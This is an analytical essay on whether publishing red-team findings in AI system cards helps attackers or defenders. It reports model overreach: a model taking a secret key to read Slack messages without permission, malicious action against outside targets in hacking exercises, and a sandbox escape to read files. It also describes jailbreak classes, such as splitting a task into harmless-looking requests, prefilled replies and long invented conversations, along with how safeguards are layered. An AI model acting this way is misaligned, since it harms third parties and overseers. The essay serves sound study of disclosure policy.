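# Do published red-team findings in AI system cards and safety reports help attackers more than defenders?

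## What system cards and safety reports reveal

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model. It describes the tests the developer ran, the risks and failures they found, and the safeguards around the model. A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse certain requests or filtering its inputs and outputs. Much of the evidence comes from red-teaming, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. Some developers also publish periodic risk reports, in which they argue from evidence how dangerous their models are. Anyone can download these documents, so both the people who want to misuse a model and the people who have to protect it can read how testers attacked it and where it failed.

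### Origins and readers

*System Cards Go Hard*, by Fakier, traces system cards to 2022, when OpenAI published what was "possibly" the first one, for its image generator DALL-E 2. Researchers at Meta were already using the term. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, later began publishing them too. Fakier distinguishes a system card, which covers how a developer deploys a model, from a model card, which describes the model itself. Developers have not kept to this distinction. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) covers malicious use and loss of control, and Google DeepMind says its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) covers the model's known limitations and safety performance.

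AI companies have published system cards and safety reports inconsistently. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments, but Fortune (2025) found in April 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had been released without a card. An AI governance expert called the card Google later published meagre. Fortune reported similar criticism of Meta's card for Llama 4, and OpenAI declined to write a safety report for GPT-4.1 because, it said, the model was "not a frontier model".

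Even the fuller reports of that spring left a lot out. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro against a checklist of what outsiders need in order to judge a test of chemical or biological danger. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met in part or in full by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. All three companies used versions of the same virology test, but Google omitted how human experts scored, and OpenAI and Anthropic omitted the margin of error.

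By 2026 Anthropic was publishing a system card with each model and a periodic risk report covering all its models, so a new card needed to state only what the new model changed. The August 2026 risk report, whose public copy is redacted, covers models and company actions up to 15 July. Google DeepMind instead publishes full results in separate safety reports and summaries in its model cards.

The developers write these documents and run most of the tests themselves, with contributions from outside testers. Reed and colleagues expect the reports to give the public evidence for safety claims and to let specialists check the methods. Fakier recommends them to people who build products on the models and must choose their own precautions. Mowshowitz, who reviews such reports regularly, worked through an Anthropic card section by section in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), two days after the model's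 release.

### Two reports from September 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) is more than 200 pages long and describes one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and blocks many dual-use tasks, which can serve attack or defence. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same trained model with looser safeguards, for vetted people and organisations. Anthropic kept this arrangement in November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

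The red-teaming pages concern jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards should block. Anthropic first tested Fable 5.1 against an automated attacker, a language model with its own safeguards removed. The attacker could make 400 calls to Fable 5.1, see which ones the safeguards had blocked, and return to an earlier point to try again. An automatic check then determined whether the attacker had achieved a concrete goal in a sealed test environment. Fable 5.1 resisted these attacks about as well as its predecessor.

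Trajectory Labs, a contracted tester, then worked for roughly 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests, trying to make Fable 5.1 reproduce attacks on publicly documented software flaws. Its staff never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone, and they found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that would work across many tasks. They did report 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic classed one as permitted repair work. In the other ten, the testers had divided the task into requests that looked harmless. Four of those ten ended in a working attack, each time with a second, less capable model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic expects that less capable models would do about as well without Fable's help, but it gives no measurement to support this. Another contracted firm, 10a Labs, sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. Anthropic describes jailbreaking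 these safeguards as "extremely difficult, though not impossible".

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, covers the first model that OpenAI rates Critical for cybersecurity. Given the right tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The card's jailbreak tests target the model alone, without the filters OpenAI uses in its products. One test uses a fixed set of hostile prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity. Attacker models wrote the prompts, and half came from an attacker that was not used in Astra's training. In a separate account of its launch preparations, OpenAI reported that Astra's refusal rate on cyber jailbreak tests was 91.5%, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

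A second test gives the attacker several turns and several attempts. For a budget of *n* attempts, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it avoids unsafe help in all *n*. This standard is hard to meet. If each attempt worked independently with probability *p*, the model would withstand all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so an attack that works once in a hundred tries would succeed at least once in a hundred attempts about 63% of the time. A refusal rate reported without an attempt budget therefore gives a defender little information about the risk from an attacker who keeps trying.

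Many findings in the failure sections concern a model that oversteps with no attacker involved. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious action against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks and counted 34 serious flags for Astra, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such figures are very useful for deciding whether to trust the model with real work, but less useful to someone who wants to turn it against others.

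### Six layers of content

The content of these documents falls into six categories: capability results, general attack classes, exact prompts or transcripts, the design of safeguards, known gaps in safeguards, and accounts of incidents. What an attacker could take from it depends on the category.

Capability results show what a model can do without restrictions. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 built full working attacks on flaws in version 147 of the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 trials. Mozilla had already repaired those flaws in version 148, and the test left out some of the browser's other defences. An attacker learns from this that the model is worth trying to misuse, but gets no help in doing so.

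When a report describes a general class of attack, readers learn the type of attack and often its success rate. OpenAI describes indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants malicious instructions in material an AI agent will read, such as a web page. The security company Gray Swan tried 1,810 such attacks on Astra and estimated that, with 15 attempts per scenario, 8.5% would succeed, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures appear without the text of the attacks, so readers cannot copy them.

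The two September cards include few of the exact prompts and transcripts that would supply that wording. OpenAI prints part of the briefing it gave to a monitor, a second model that reads the first one's reasoning, but the passage explains what a particular test measures and contains no attack. Elsewhere, OpenAI summarises failures in its own words. For example, when asked to look into duplicate notifications, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without explicit permission. Anthropic likewise describes the 11 candidate breaks without printing the requests. Test questions are scarce too. Reed and colleagues found no sample question from a chemical or biological benchmark in any of the three reports they examined, and argued that a single one, partly blacked out if necessary, would show readers how hard the test is.

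Developers have become fairly open about how their safeguards are designed. Anthropic explains that a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all of Fable 5.1's traffic and passes anything related to hacking to a separate language model, which evaluates the exchange. The two results together determine whether the exchange is blocked. When it is, an older and weaker Claude model answers in place of Fable on most interfaces. Attackers can learn the number and order of the barriers from this description, as can rival developers who want to build the same system.

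Developers also disclose known gaps, where their protections are weaker. Without product instructions or production filters, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of plainly harmful requests, compared with 96.34% for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to questions about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1's rate rose to 99.53% with the standing instructions that Anthropic uses on its own website. These results show companies that build on the bare model what their own instructions have to make up for. They also show attackers that the model is more vulnerable on questions about illegal drugs and when used without those instructions. OpenAI makes a broader admission, that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor.

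System cards and safety reports also describe incidents that happened outside the planned measurements. During external testing, Mythos 5.1 used a flaw in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity and reported it "for transparency". OpenAI's card refers to an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which earlier OpenAI models misbehaved in connection with difficult hacking tests. OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing afterwards.

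A single passage can contain several layers. Anthropic's one paragraph on Trajectory Labs includes an attack class, a gap and a capability result, so a developer that wanted to withhold one of the three would have to rewrite the paragraph. The layers also differ in how directly they affect an attacker's position, and Anthropic's jailbreak severity scale helps show how. It measures how far a jailbreak takes the attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much human effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker can obtain it, which Anthropic calls discoverability. Publishing a working prompt immediately raises discoverability, while publishing a refusal rate barely changes it.

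### Hosted and open-weight models

Claude and GPT-6 Astra are hosted models, which run on their developers' servers, so the developers can change the safeguards after release. Anthropic's listed protections against biological and chemical misuse include rapid responses to jailbreaks and threat intelligence, which is information about attackers, their methods and the weaknesses they use, gathered to guide defence. OpenAI retests new models against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds. When a hosted model's card describes a weakness, the developer may already have fixed it, or may fix it for every user at once the following week.

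Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4. The developer can fix the next version, but it cannot recall or fix copies that people have already downloaded, so a published weakness remains in those copies for as long as people use them. Someone running a private copy can also leave off the filters that run beside the model. Companies that run the model in their own products can still act on the published finding, but each can protect only its own service.

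### The question

For each layer, the question is whether publishing it causes more successful misuse than it prevents, compared with the same developer leaving it out for the same model.

"Successful" excludes attempts that the safeguards stop. A card that leads a thousand people to try an old attack on a repaired model therefore does little harm by this measure. Misuse of other models also counts, because a technique or defence described for one model may work on another.

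A developer that doesn't publish a finding can still use it to repair its own model, and may show the details privately to outside experts. Attackers can also probe a hosted model themselves, as Trajectory Labs did in about two working weeks' worth of hours. Publication therefore matters only where it helps attackers find something they would have missed or found later, or leads defenders to fix something they would otherwise have left unfixed. For some layers, it may make almost no difference to either side.

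## The case for withholding methods and examples

The argument for leaving attack details out of system cards starts from the idea of an information hazard, which *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Bostrom thought that in many cases the best response is to carry on as if the hazard did not exist, because the benefits of information may far outweigh its harms. But several of the hazards he described can appear in a system card.

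A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) contains a mild example, the standing instructions under which an early version of Opus 4 searched dark-web markets for nuclear material. Anyone could copy that text, but it would probably have achieved little, because Anthropic retrained the model before release and found that it then followed such instructions very rarely.

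An idea hazard is a general idea that can enable harm even without specifics. Bostrom's example is the idea of building a bomb from nuclear fission, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. In the same card, Anthropic reported that attacks in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's reply were sometimes effective. A capable reader who had never heard of this technique could work out a version from the description alone.

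An attention hazard arises when someone makes known information more prominent. Anthropic had already published a jailbreak technique that relies on long invented conversations. The Opus 4 system card then reported that, on one test using this technique, the model still complied with about 25% of requests for harmful advice, almost exactly the rate for older models. Attackers could have read about the technique elsewhere, but the card gave them evidence that it was still worth trying.

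### The cost of searching

Bostrom points out that there are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary faces "a vast search task" in finding the most promising one. Someone trying to misuse a model has a smaller version of this problem. Suppose there are *N* plausible approaches, *k* of them work, and the attacker tries them in random order without repeating any. The expected number of tries needed to find one that works is (*N* + 1)/(*k* + 1). With 1,000 approaches, four of which work, that is about 200 tries. If a report narrows the field to 50 approaches that include all four, the expected number falls to about 10, a 95% reduction, even if the report doesn't include any prompts.

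How much this saving matters depends on who is searching. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) distinguish two situations. If the likely bad actors are few and sophisticated, sharing an easily discovered hazard does little harm, because they already know it or will soon find it. If they are many and unsophisticated, most of them might never make even an easy discovery alone. Misuse of a public chatbot looks more like the second case. The 74 hours that Trajectory Labs spent attacking Claude Fable 5.1 would not deter an organised criminal group, but few casual users would spend that long. Automation weakens the argument, though. Anthropic's automated attacker could make 400 calls to the model, so 200 tries would take little effort for someone with a similar tool.

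MLCommons, an organisation that builds AI benchmarks, applies a test of this kind in the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026). It asks whether a release merely documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it. On that basis it publishes broad attack categories and overall grades, but withholds the exact prompts, the code and the names of the specific attacks in each category. Even the name of a category can help attackers, though, because it shortens their search.

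### Telling attackers where to look

Red-team findings are more useful to an attacker than a random collection of ideas because the testers have already discarded most of what failed. Bostrom made a similar point about defenders in general: the better they focus on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an adversary. Lewis and colleagues give a historical example in which public concern in the United States about bioterrorism, without any technical detail, was enough to prompt Al-Qaeda to begin its own bioterror programme.

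Lee (2024), in *No Safety Without Standards*, described the worry that published AI red-team results may give adversaries "a blueprint for exploitation". Lee reported that this worry had been the reason for limiting the release of red-team data. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI explained its safeguards while "holding back sensitive details that could help bad actors get around our safeguards". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns more narrowly that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a model could be sensitive to share, even where tests of dangerous capabilities are of mutual interest.

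MLCommons has turned the concern into a rule for one category, weapons that kill indiscriminately. For these, it expects to publish only results pooled across all the models in a benchmark. It singled out this category because the worst outcomes are catastrophic and a lack of specialised knowledge holds attackers back. All eight models in the current release are open-weight, so an attacker could use separate scores to choose which one to download. For child sexual exploitation, MLCommons plans to publish separate scores once it can report margins of error, because child-safety experts advised that they would help the organisations that respond to such abuse.

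Bostrom also warned that clumsy suppression can backfire, because an adversary who notices that an idea is being hidden may infer that it is valuable. A black bar over one paragraph of a risk report could have this effect. Lewis and colleagues found that late attempts at secrecy can be counterproductive, since a public quarrel over whether to release something draws attention to it. Both are reasons to decide what to omit before drafting a document.

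### Harmless fragments

Details that developers publish may be harmless individually but dangerous when combined. Trajectory Labs' testers got their results by dividing a task into requests that each looked harmless, and a patient reader can similarly piece together information from several published documents. One card gives the order of the safeguards, another names a class of attack, and a third shows which subjects a model handles badly.

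Lewis and colleagues compare such information to pieces of a puzzle. A piece is less hazardous when more of the other pieces are unknown, and the hardest piece to discover is the most hazardous. A passage can therefore become more dangerous after publication as other people fill in the missing pieces, and a developer that reviews each document separately will miss this.

Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, describes repeated citation of public hazards as a tragedy of the commons, because each new citation seems nearly harmless but together they put dangerous details within everyone's reach. He deliberately left citations out of his own passage on such hazards.

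Taken alone, this argument has no obvious limit, because almost any sentence could help an attacker when combined with other information. Lewis and colleagues limit it by treating information as high-risk only if it adds significantly to the harm people could already do with what is widely available. Most refusal rates would fall well below that threshold, but a working prompt against a current model would usually meet it.

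### Mistakes that cannot be undone

A developer can publish a withheld finding if it later decides the finding is harmless, but it cannot take back a published one that proves dangerous. MLCommons therefore treated every disclosure decision for its benchmark as irreversible, and judged each item by the worst harm it could realistically cause rather than the typical harm. Lewis and colleagues also regard uncertainty about a hazard as a reason for caution, because underestimating a hazard usually does more harm than overestimating it.

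The argument for withholding is strongest for open-weight models, because nobody can repair the copies already released. It is weaker for hosted models unless the same technique works elsewhere. The comparison above also leaves out the harm to defenders who could have used the finding but go without it while publication is delayed.

### What happened in biology

Biologists have had to make these decisions about real papers. In 2001, Australian researchers reported that an engineered mousepox virus killed mice vaccinated against ordinary mousepox. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so critics feared that the paper would help someone make a smallpox virus that vaccines could not stop. Its defenders replied that it served as a warning that vaccines alone were insufficient, and that it prompted work on drugs. A decade later, two laboratories made H5N1 bird flu transmissible between mammals, and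 an American advisory board recommended against publishing the papers. Supporters of publication argued that health authorities needed to know which mutations to look for. Lewis and colleagues consider the arguments about those papers largely unresolved.

Esvelt's example is a team that assembled horsepox, another relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. Specialists already knew that such assembly was possible, so they learned little from the team's paper. Most other people would not have made the connection to smallpox without reading about it in the news. Bostrom calls this kind of risk an attention hazard.

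In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that they said existing antitoxins did not neutralise. Their journal let them publish without the genetic sequence because no treatment was known, but this also limited the number of groups able to work on one. When other laboratories eventually obtained the organism, they found that an existing antitoxin did work, so secrecy had delayed the correction of a false alarm.

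Lewis and colleagues recommend anticipating hazards before research begins, comparing how much a result would help good and bad actors, and disclosing it in whatever way puts bad actors at the greatest disadvantage. They do not conclude that biologists should withhold dangerous results as a rule. They set a higher bar for publishing the mousepox result, whose misuse could threaten civilisation, than for the toxin, whose worst plausible use was as a weapon of terror. By the same reasoning, a developer should be more reluctant to publish a jailbreak that yields help with a pandemic virus than one that yields a phishing email.

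The virology precedent fits system cards imperfectly. Exact prompts are more hazardous than the comparison suggests, because someone who finds a working prompt needs only to paste it, while a reader of a virology paper still needs a laboratory and practical skill that papers seldom convey. But a developer can sometimes fix a hosted model within a week, and nobody can immunize an entire population that quickly.

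### The ADVERSA disclosure statement

Owiredu-Ashley (2026) applies this reasoning in *ADVERSA*. He used a language model trained for attack to try to jailbreak Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 in 15 conversations of up to ten rounds each, and four of the conversations ended in a jailbreak.

Owiredu-Ashley withheld the exact prompts because he thought precise templates could help attackers without a matching benefit to research. He named the general strategies (presenting a request as academic, simulated or operational work) because earlier papers had already described them. He also withheld two of the five test objectives but offered summaries of them to verified safety researchers. Researchers who want to replicate the study can ask him for the full material. He did not notify any of the three companies before publishing because he had found no new technical weakness.

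Owiredu-Ashley's results give some support to this division. Three of the four jailbreaks succeeded in the first round, which suggests that success depended mostly on the opening wording and that this was the part worth protecting. But the experiment took only 65 minutes, so anyone with a comparable attacker model could find new wording quickly. He even lists the attacker model among the materials he releases, so withholding the prompts offers less protection than it seems to. He also reports which strategy worked on which model. By Bostrom's account, that creates an attention hazard even though the strategies were old. The study ran one conversation for each pairing of model and objective, which is too few to settle how much the withheld wording was worth.

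Published failures can also contaminate later models. Claude Opus 4's training data included around 150,000 transcripts from an earlier study of deceptive behaviour, and Anthropic found an early version of the model repeating details of the study's fictional scenario as if they were real. Anthropic could no longer rely on related tests for that model, and it began adding machine-readable markers to its public transcripts so developers can exclude them from training.

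### Weak safeguards behind closed doors

The main objection is that secrecy also protects a developer whose safeguards are poor. Bostrom acknowledges that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and he quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's view that access to secrets is the chief source of power for many insiders. AI developers already have considerable control over what outsiders can report. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said that outside testers need its approval to publish results from pre-release testing, and that it has the final say over the content of its system cards.

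Supporters of withholding can reply that a developer can still show a regulator or an independent reviewer the findings it keeps from the public. Lee proposed that companies send their red-team results to a central body, with detailed logs of the steps they took to fix the problems. MLCommons reserves its complete evidence for authorised auditors, and has already let a member organisation review how it implemented the attacks. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that researchers who withhold something say publicly what is missing, why they left it out, who can get access and when they will reconsider. Readers would then at least know that a gap exists, although a very specific list would give attackers the kind of hint Bostrom warned about.

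The reply works only if the private reader is independent of the developer and sees the evidence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which concerns outside evaluators, assumes that they share their full findings with the developer's staff, and counts a lower risk of exposing vulnerabilities as an advantage of publishing nothing. That arrangement helps a conscientious company repair its model, but outsiders have no way to tell whether a company is negligent. Anthropic's safety policy goes further. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an independent third party will review a risk report that Anthropic considers significantly redacted, but only if the model is also "highly capable", which GovAI describes as a very high bar.

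## The case for publishing methods and examples

People who favour detailed publication assume that capable attackers will eventually work out how a system operates whatever its maker does, so the maker should build it to stay secure even then. They draw on two older arguments, one from military cryptography and one from the software industry.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In January 1883, Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for an army's cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*, an article in a French military journal. The second is that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The third is that the people using it can remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they like. Cryptographers now call the second requirement Kerckhoffs's principle, meaning that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything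 about it except the key.

He objected to secret code tables, dictionaries and machines for practical reasons. If many officers carried these materials, the army could lose them in any engagement, so in effect only the commanders-in-chief could use the cipher.

Kerckhoffs also published an attack. He was amazed that French military teachers recommended ciphers that a moderately experienced codebreaker could solve in under an hour. He promised his readers a new method for breaking some of the most widely used ciphers, and did not think this made him a bad citizen, because foreign enemies could easily exploit the weakness themselves. A tester who publishes a working jailbreak today could make the same argument.

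The security technologist Bruce Schneier pointed out in *Crypto-Gram* (2002) that the principle does not imply that publishing a design does any good. He argued that publication helps in cryptography because many people are able and willing to examine a new cipher, and because others on the same side are building ciphers and can learn from the mistakes. He would keep missile guidance classified because it does not meet the second condition. AI safeguards are closer to ciphers, since many researchers study jailbreaks and several companies build similar defences, although those companies are also rivals.

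### Full disclosure as pressure

Full disclosure means publishing a flaw's details at once, whether or not a fix exists. In *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (January 2007), Schneier argued that the case for secrecy rests on two false assumptions: that attackers cannot find flaws themselves, and that companies will spend money fixing flaws nobody knows about. A flaw hurts a company's customers much more than it hurts the company, so the company treats it as a public relations problem. Publishing the details makes that problem worse, and fixing the flaw is the quickest way to end it.

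He supported this with a short history of the industry but gave no figures. Companies ignored flaws that researchers reported privately, and called flaws "theoretical" when researchers announced them without the details. Companies started fixing flaws only once researchers published everything.

Schneier nevertheless approved of coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher tells the company privately first and publishes after a fix or a deadline. He thought it worked only because the company knew that full publication would follow. An earlier blog post, Shostack + Friends' *"Faux" Disclosure* (2006), put more weight on the threat of publication, arguing that companies fix flaws because they fear disclosure and its effect on customers. On that view, researchers don't need to publish a working attack as long as companies believe that someone will.

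This mechanism is weaker for system cards because the developer writes them and can leave out embarrassing results, whereas Schneier's researchers were outsiders with their own reasons to publish. OpenAI's right to approve what its pre-release testers publish weakens the threat of publication further. Developers still face some pressure, because a company that reports attack results with every model has a reason to fix the worst failures before release, and outsiders such as Owiredu-Ashley can attack released models without the developer's permission.

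### Attackers, customers and lawmakers

Owiredu-Ashley's automated attacker found four jailbreaks in 65 minutes, which also supports the claim that capable attackers don't need the reports. Withholding such methods mainly affects people who wouldn't do even that much work. In *The Non-Security of Secrecy*, Schneier (2004) conceded that secrecy keeps "dumb" terrorists uninformed, but objected that it also prevents citizens from judging the countermeasures. Many people who might misuse a public chatbot are probably unskilled too, so the claim about capable attackers is one of the weaker arguments for printing exact prompts.

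A stronger argument is that published methods let people compare AI systems. In 2004 the US Department of Homeland Security wanted telephone companies' reports of network failures kept secret, for fear of giving terrorists a "virtual road map". Schneier replied that public reports force the companies to improve and let customers choose the most reliable one. People choosing between AI models, and lawmakers deciding whether a developer is careless, also need to make comparisons. They can't compare one refusal rate with another unless they know how many attempts the attackers had, what tools they used and which safeguards were switched on, and developers can publish those facts without including a working prompt.

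### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

A claim of danger without supporting detail is also hard to tell from advertising. Security researchers faced this problem at a Las Vegas conference in 2006, where two of them showed a video of a break-in to an Apple laptop. Schneier's *Faux Disclosure* (2006) recommended an essay that used "faux disclosure" to mean disclosing a flaw without really disclosing it.

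Twenty years later the argument was about an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that the model, a forerunner of Mythos 5.1, had found thousands of high-severity software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic kept the model from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations so that they could repair their own software first. It described a few flaws that were already fixed, such as a 27-year-old one in the OpenBSD operating system that let an attacker crash a machine remotely.

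Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave the technical account in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. More than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired, and the team considered it irresponsible to describe those. It admitted that withholding the details made some claims "difficult to verify", and it published cryptographic fingerprints of some of the withheld reports so that it could later prove it already had them. Its main numerical evidence was a review of 198 reports, in which outside contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating 89% of the time. The team calculated that if that rate held for the remaining reports, there would be over a thousand more critical flaws.

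Anthropic's system card has less information on this point. Its seven pages on cybersecurity cover benchmark scores, a test on the Firefox browser and some simulated break-ins run by outside testers, including two that the model failed. They don't include a count of newly discovered flaws or a false-alarm rate.

In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier and David Lie called the published successes a "highlight reel". They wanted to know how often the model had reported flaws in sound code, because a model that raises thousands of false alarms still needs skilled people to sort through them. They asked for independent audits and compulsory publication of overall performance figures. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, went further and proposed discounting AI companies' claims almost entirely until someone independent had checked them. *Against credulous AI hype* raised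 the possibility that Anthropic was building up interest before its stock market listing, which readers in April had little means of ruling out.

When Anthropic gave details, outsiders could test them. Mythos Preview built full working attacks in 181 of 250 Firefox trials. Anthropic disclosed in the system card that an earlier Claude model had found the flaws and that almost every success used the same two flaws. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a hostile blog post by flyingpenguin, focused on a second chart, in which the rate of full working attacks fell from 72.4% to 4.4% once those two flaws were removed. It concluded that Mythos Preview was no better than the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

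The same chart contradicts that conclusion. *Firefox 147*, a transcription of the results, shows that without the two flaws Mythos Preview still gained at least partial control in 85.2% of trials, compared with 12.0% for Sonnet 4.6. It built 11 full attacks to Sonnet's two, a split that would occur by chance only about one time in fifty if the trials were independent. The headline figure did depend on two flaws, as the critic said, but Mythos Preview kept its advantage without them. Readers could not have established either point from the headline figure alone.

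Because Anthropic described two repaired flaws in full, outsiders could also run experiments on them, which they could not do with the thousands it withheld. The security company AISLE, which sells its own flaw-finding system, gave the relevant code to small, cheap models. Its *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reported that all eight models spotted the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. A penetration tester, someone paid to break into systems with permission, replied in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* that AISLE had supplied strong hints and that only one of the eight fully recovered the harder OpenBSD flaw. The same essay describes a test in which another company, Semgrep, pointed several models at the right files without such hints, and none of them found either flaw.

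Six weeks after the launch, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) supplied much of the missing information. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, assessed 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real flaws and confirmed the high or critical rating for 62.4%. Mozilla also fixed 271 flaws in Firefox while testing the model. The model could therefore find real flaws, but its severity ratings were often too high. An attacker gains nothing from an overall false-alarm rate. In April, Anthropic could have published one for its 198 reviewed reports without exposing any flaw.

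The dispute continued because most of the individual findings were still secret. In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was asking for trust, but he also asserted that Mythos was no better than other models at finding flaws. One of his readers pointed out that he couldn't know that without the missing data either.

More errors came to light as Anthropic released individual records. By late summer it had a public ledger of findings, which Garrity (2026) checked for the security company VulnCheck in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Anthropic's summary page listed 421 repaired findings, while the ledger listed 202. Among the flaws for which the ledger showed ratings from both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

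Full reports allow the closest checking because they let readers find errors that a summary can hide. In November an Anthropic scanning service sent the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, 45 claimed vulnerabilities with supporting files. Stenberg wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five. Most of the others were ordinary bugs, but one report had the problem backwards, and its proposed repair would have created the weakness it warned about. The service had rated 44 of the 45 as low severity, so the result is weak evidence about the serious flaws announced in April.

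All of these disputes concern how capable a model is. They are a good reason to publish totals, failures, test conditions and descriptions of fixed flaws, but a much weaker reason to publish a jailbreak that still works.

### What serves as the key

Kerckhoffs could let the enemy know everything else because security depended only on the key. A random key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so an attacker who tries them one by one needs about 2ⁿ⁻¹ attempts on average, which is infeasible when *n* is 128. The computer scientist Ed Felten, commenting on *Security Through Obscurity*, a 2008 post from CERIAS, a Purdue University security centre, noted that one can calculate the odds of guessing a key but not of guessing a secret design. If a key leaks, its owner can replace it with a new, unrelated one.

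A language model's safeguards have no equivalent of a cipher's key, which an enemy would still lack after capturing the cipher machine. The model's refusals are tendencies learned in training, and nobody can calculate how many wordings would get past them. A hosted model's files are secret, but a jailbreaker doesn't need them, because anyone attacking a public chatbot is already an authorised user.

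Since October 2026, Anthropic has offered vetted security professionals three levels of access to models with looser safeguards. This arrangement comes closer to a cipher key that an army can change, because Anthropic can withdraw an account. But it protects only the versions that the public can't use.

The best reply for a public model is that repairing it can serve the same purpose as changing a key. A developer that finds a jailbreak can retrain a hosted model or adjust its filters, then publish the old method once it has stopped working. This reply fails for open-weight models. Even for hosted models the comparison is imperfect, because a repaired model shares most of its training with the previous one, and a variation on the published wording may still succeed. Kerckhoffs called the freedom to change keys essential but deceptive, and warned armies not to count on it through a long campaign.

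Schneier had considered systems whose secrets can't be reduced to a single key. Airline security has dozens of secrets, from the design of the cockpit door to the settings of the bomb detectors. He advised depending on as few secrets as possible and ranking the rest. In a company network, the exact firewall settings need more protection than the firewall's location, which needs more than its brand. He also held that anything a system must keep secret to stay secure is part of the key. By that standard, the key includes a jailbreak that still works but not the general design of the safeguards.

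In a CERIAS post, a writer who had helped popularise the slogan "no security through obscurity" objects that people were misusing it and that even imperfect secrecy has value. Hiding a flaw makes attackers work harder, and their probing may expose them. The writer says people who publish flaws to force repairs often harm the public, but also warns that owners cannot rely on hiding a flaw indefinitely. The post recommends several layers of protection, so that a system can tolerate one published flaw until someone repairs it.

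## The case for giving different readers different amounts of detail

Schneier's advice to rank secrets by importance leads to a middle position between withholding and publishing. On this view, a developer should publish its findings, share its methods with parties it trusts, and explain how to exploit a specific weakness only to people who can fix it. Much of what both sides argue is compatible with this division. The hard cases are detailed methods and accounts of how testers got a model to perform at its best, because specialists need them to judge a test but capable attackers could also use them.

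### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, turned this idea into a list called *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. The list covers tests of whether a model could help someone cause biological harm. These include benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves people's performance on a task. The Forum's precautionary starting rule is that information should reach a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it won't help attackers or attract them.

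Tier 1 is for the public. It includes the research question, the field of biology, the general design of the test, the expertise of any human participants, results on public benchmarks and the study's limitations. A report would normally also name the models, explain how the testers calculated the results and give the main findings, including the level of risk before and after safeguards. For a benchmark, the report should show one sample question, with details such as the name of the virus blacked out if necessary.

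Tier 2 is for trusted networks, such as government agencies, researchers, other AI developers and key vendors. They may receive detailed methods, a full interpretation of the results, and some description of the techniques testers used to raise the model's performance. They may also receive full threat models, which specify who might attack and how, although the Forum would keep these mostly private if the threat were severe enough.

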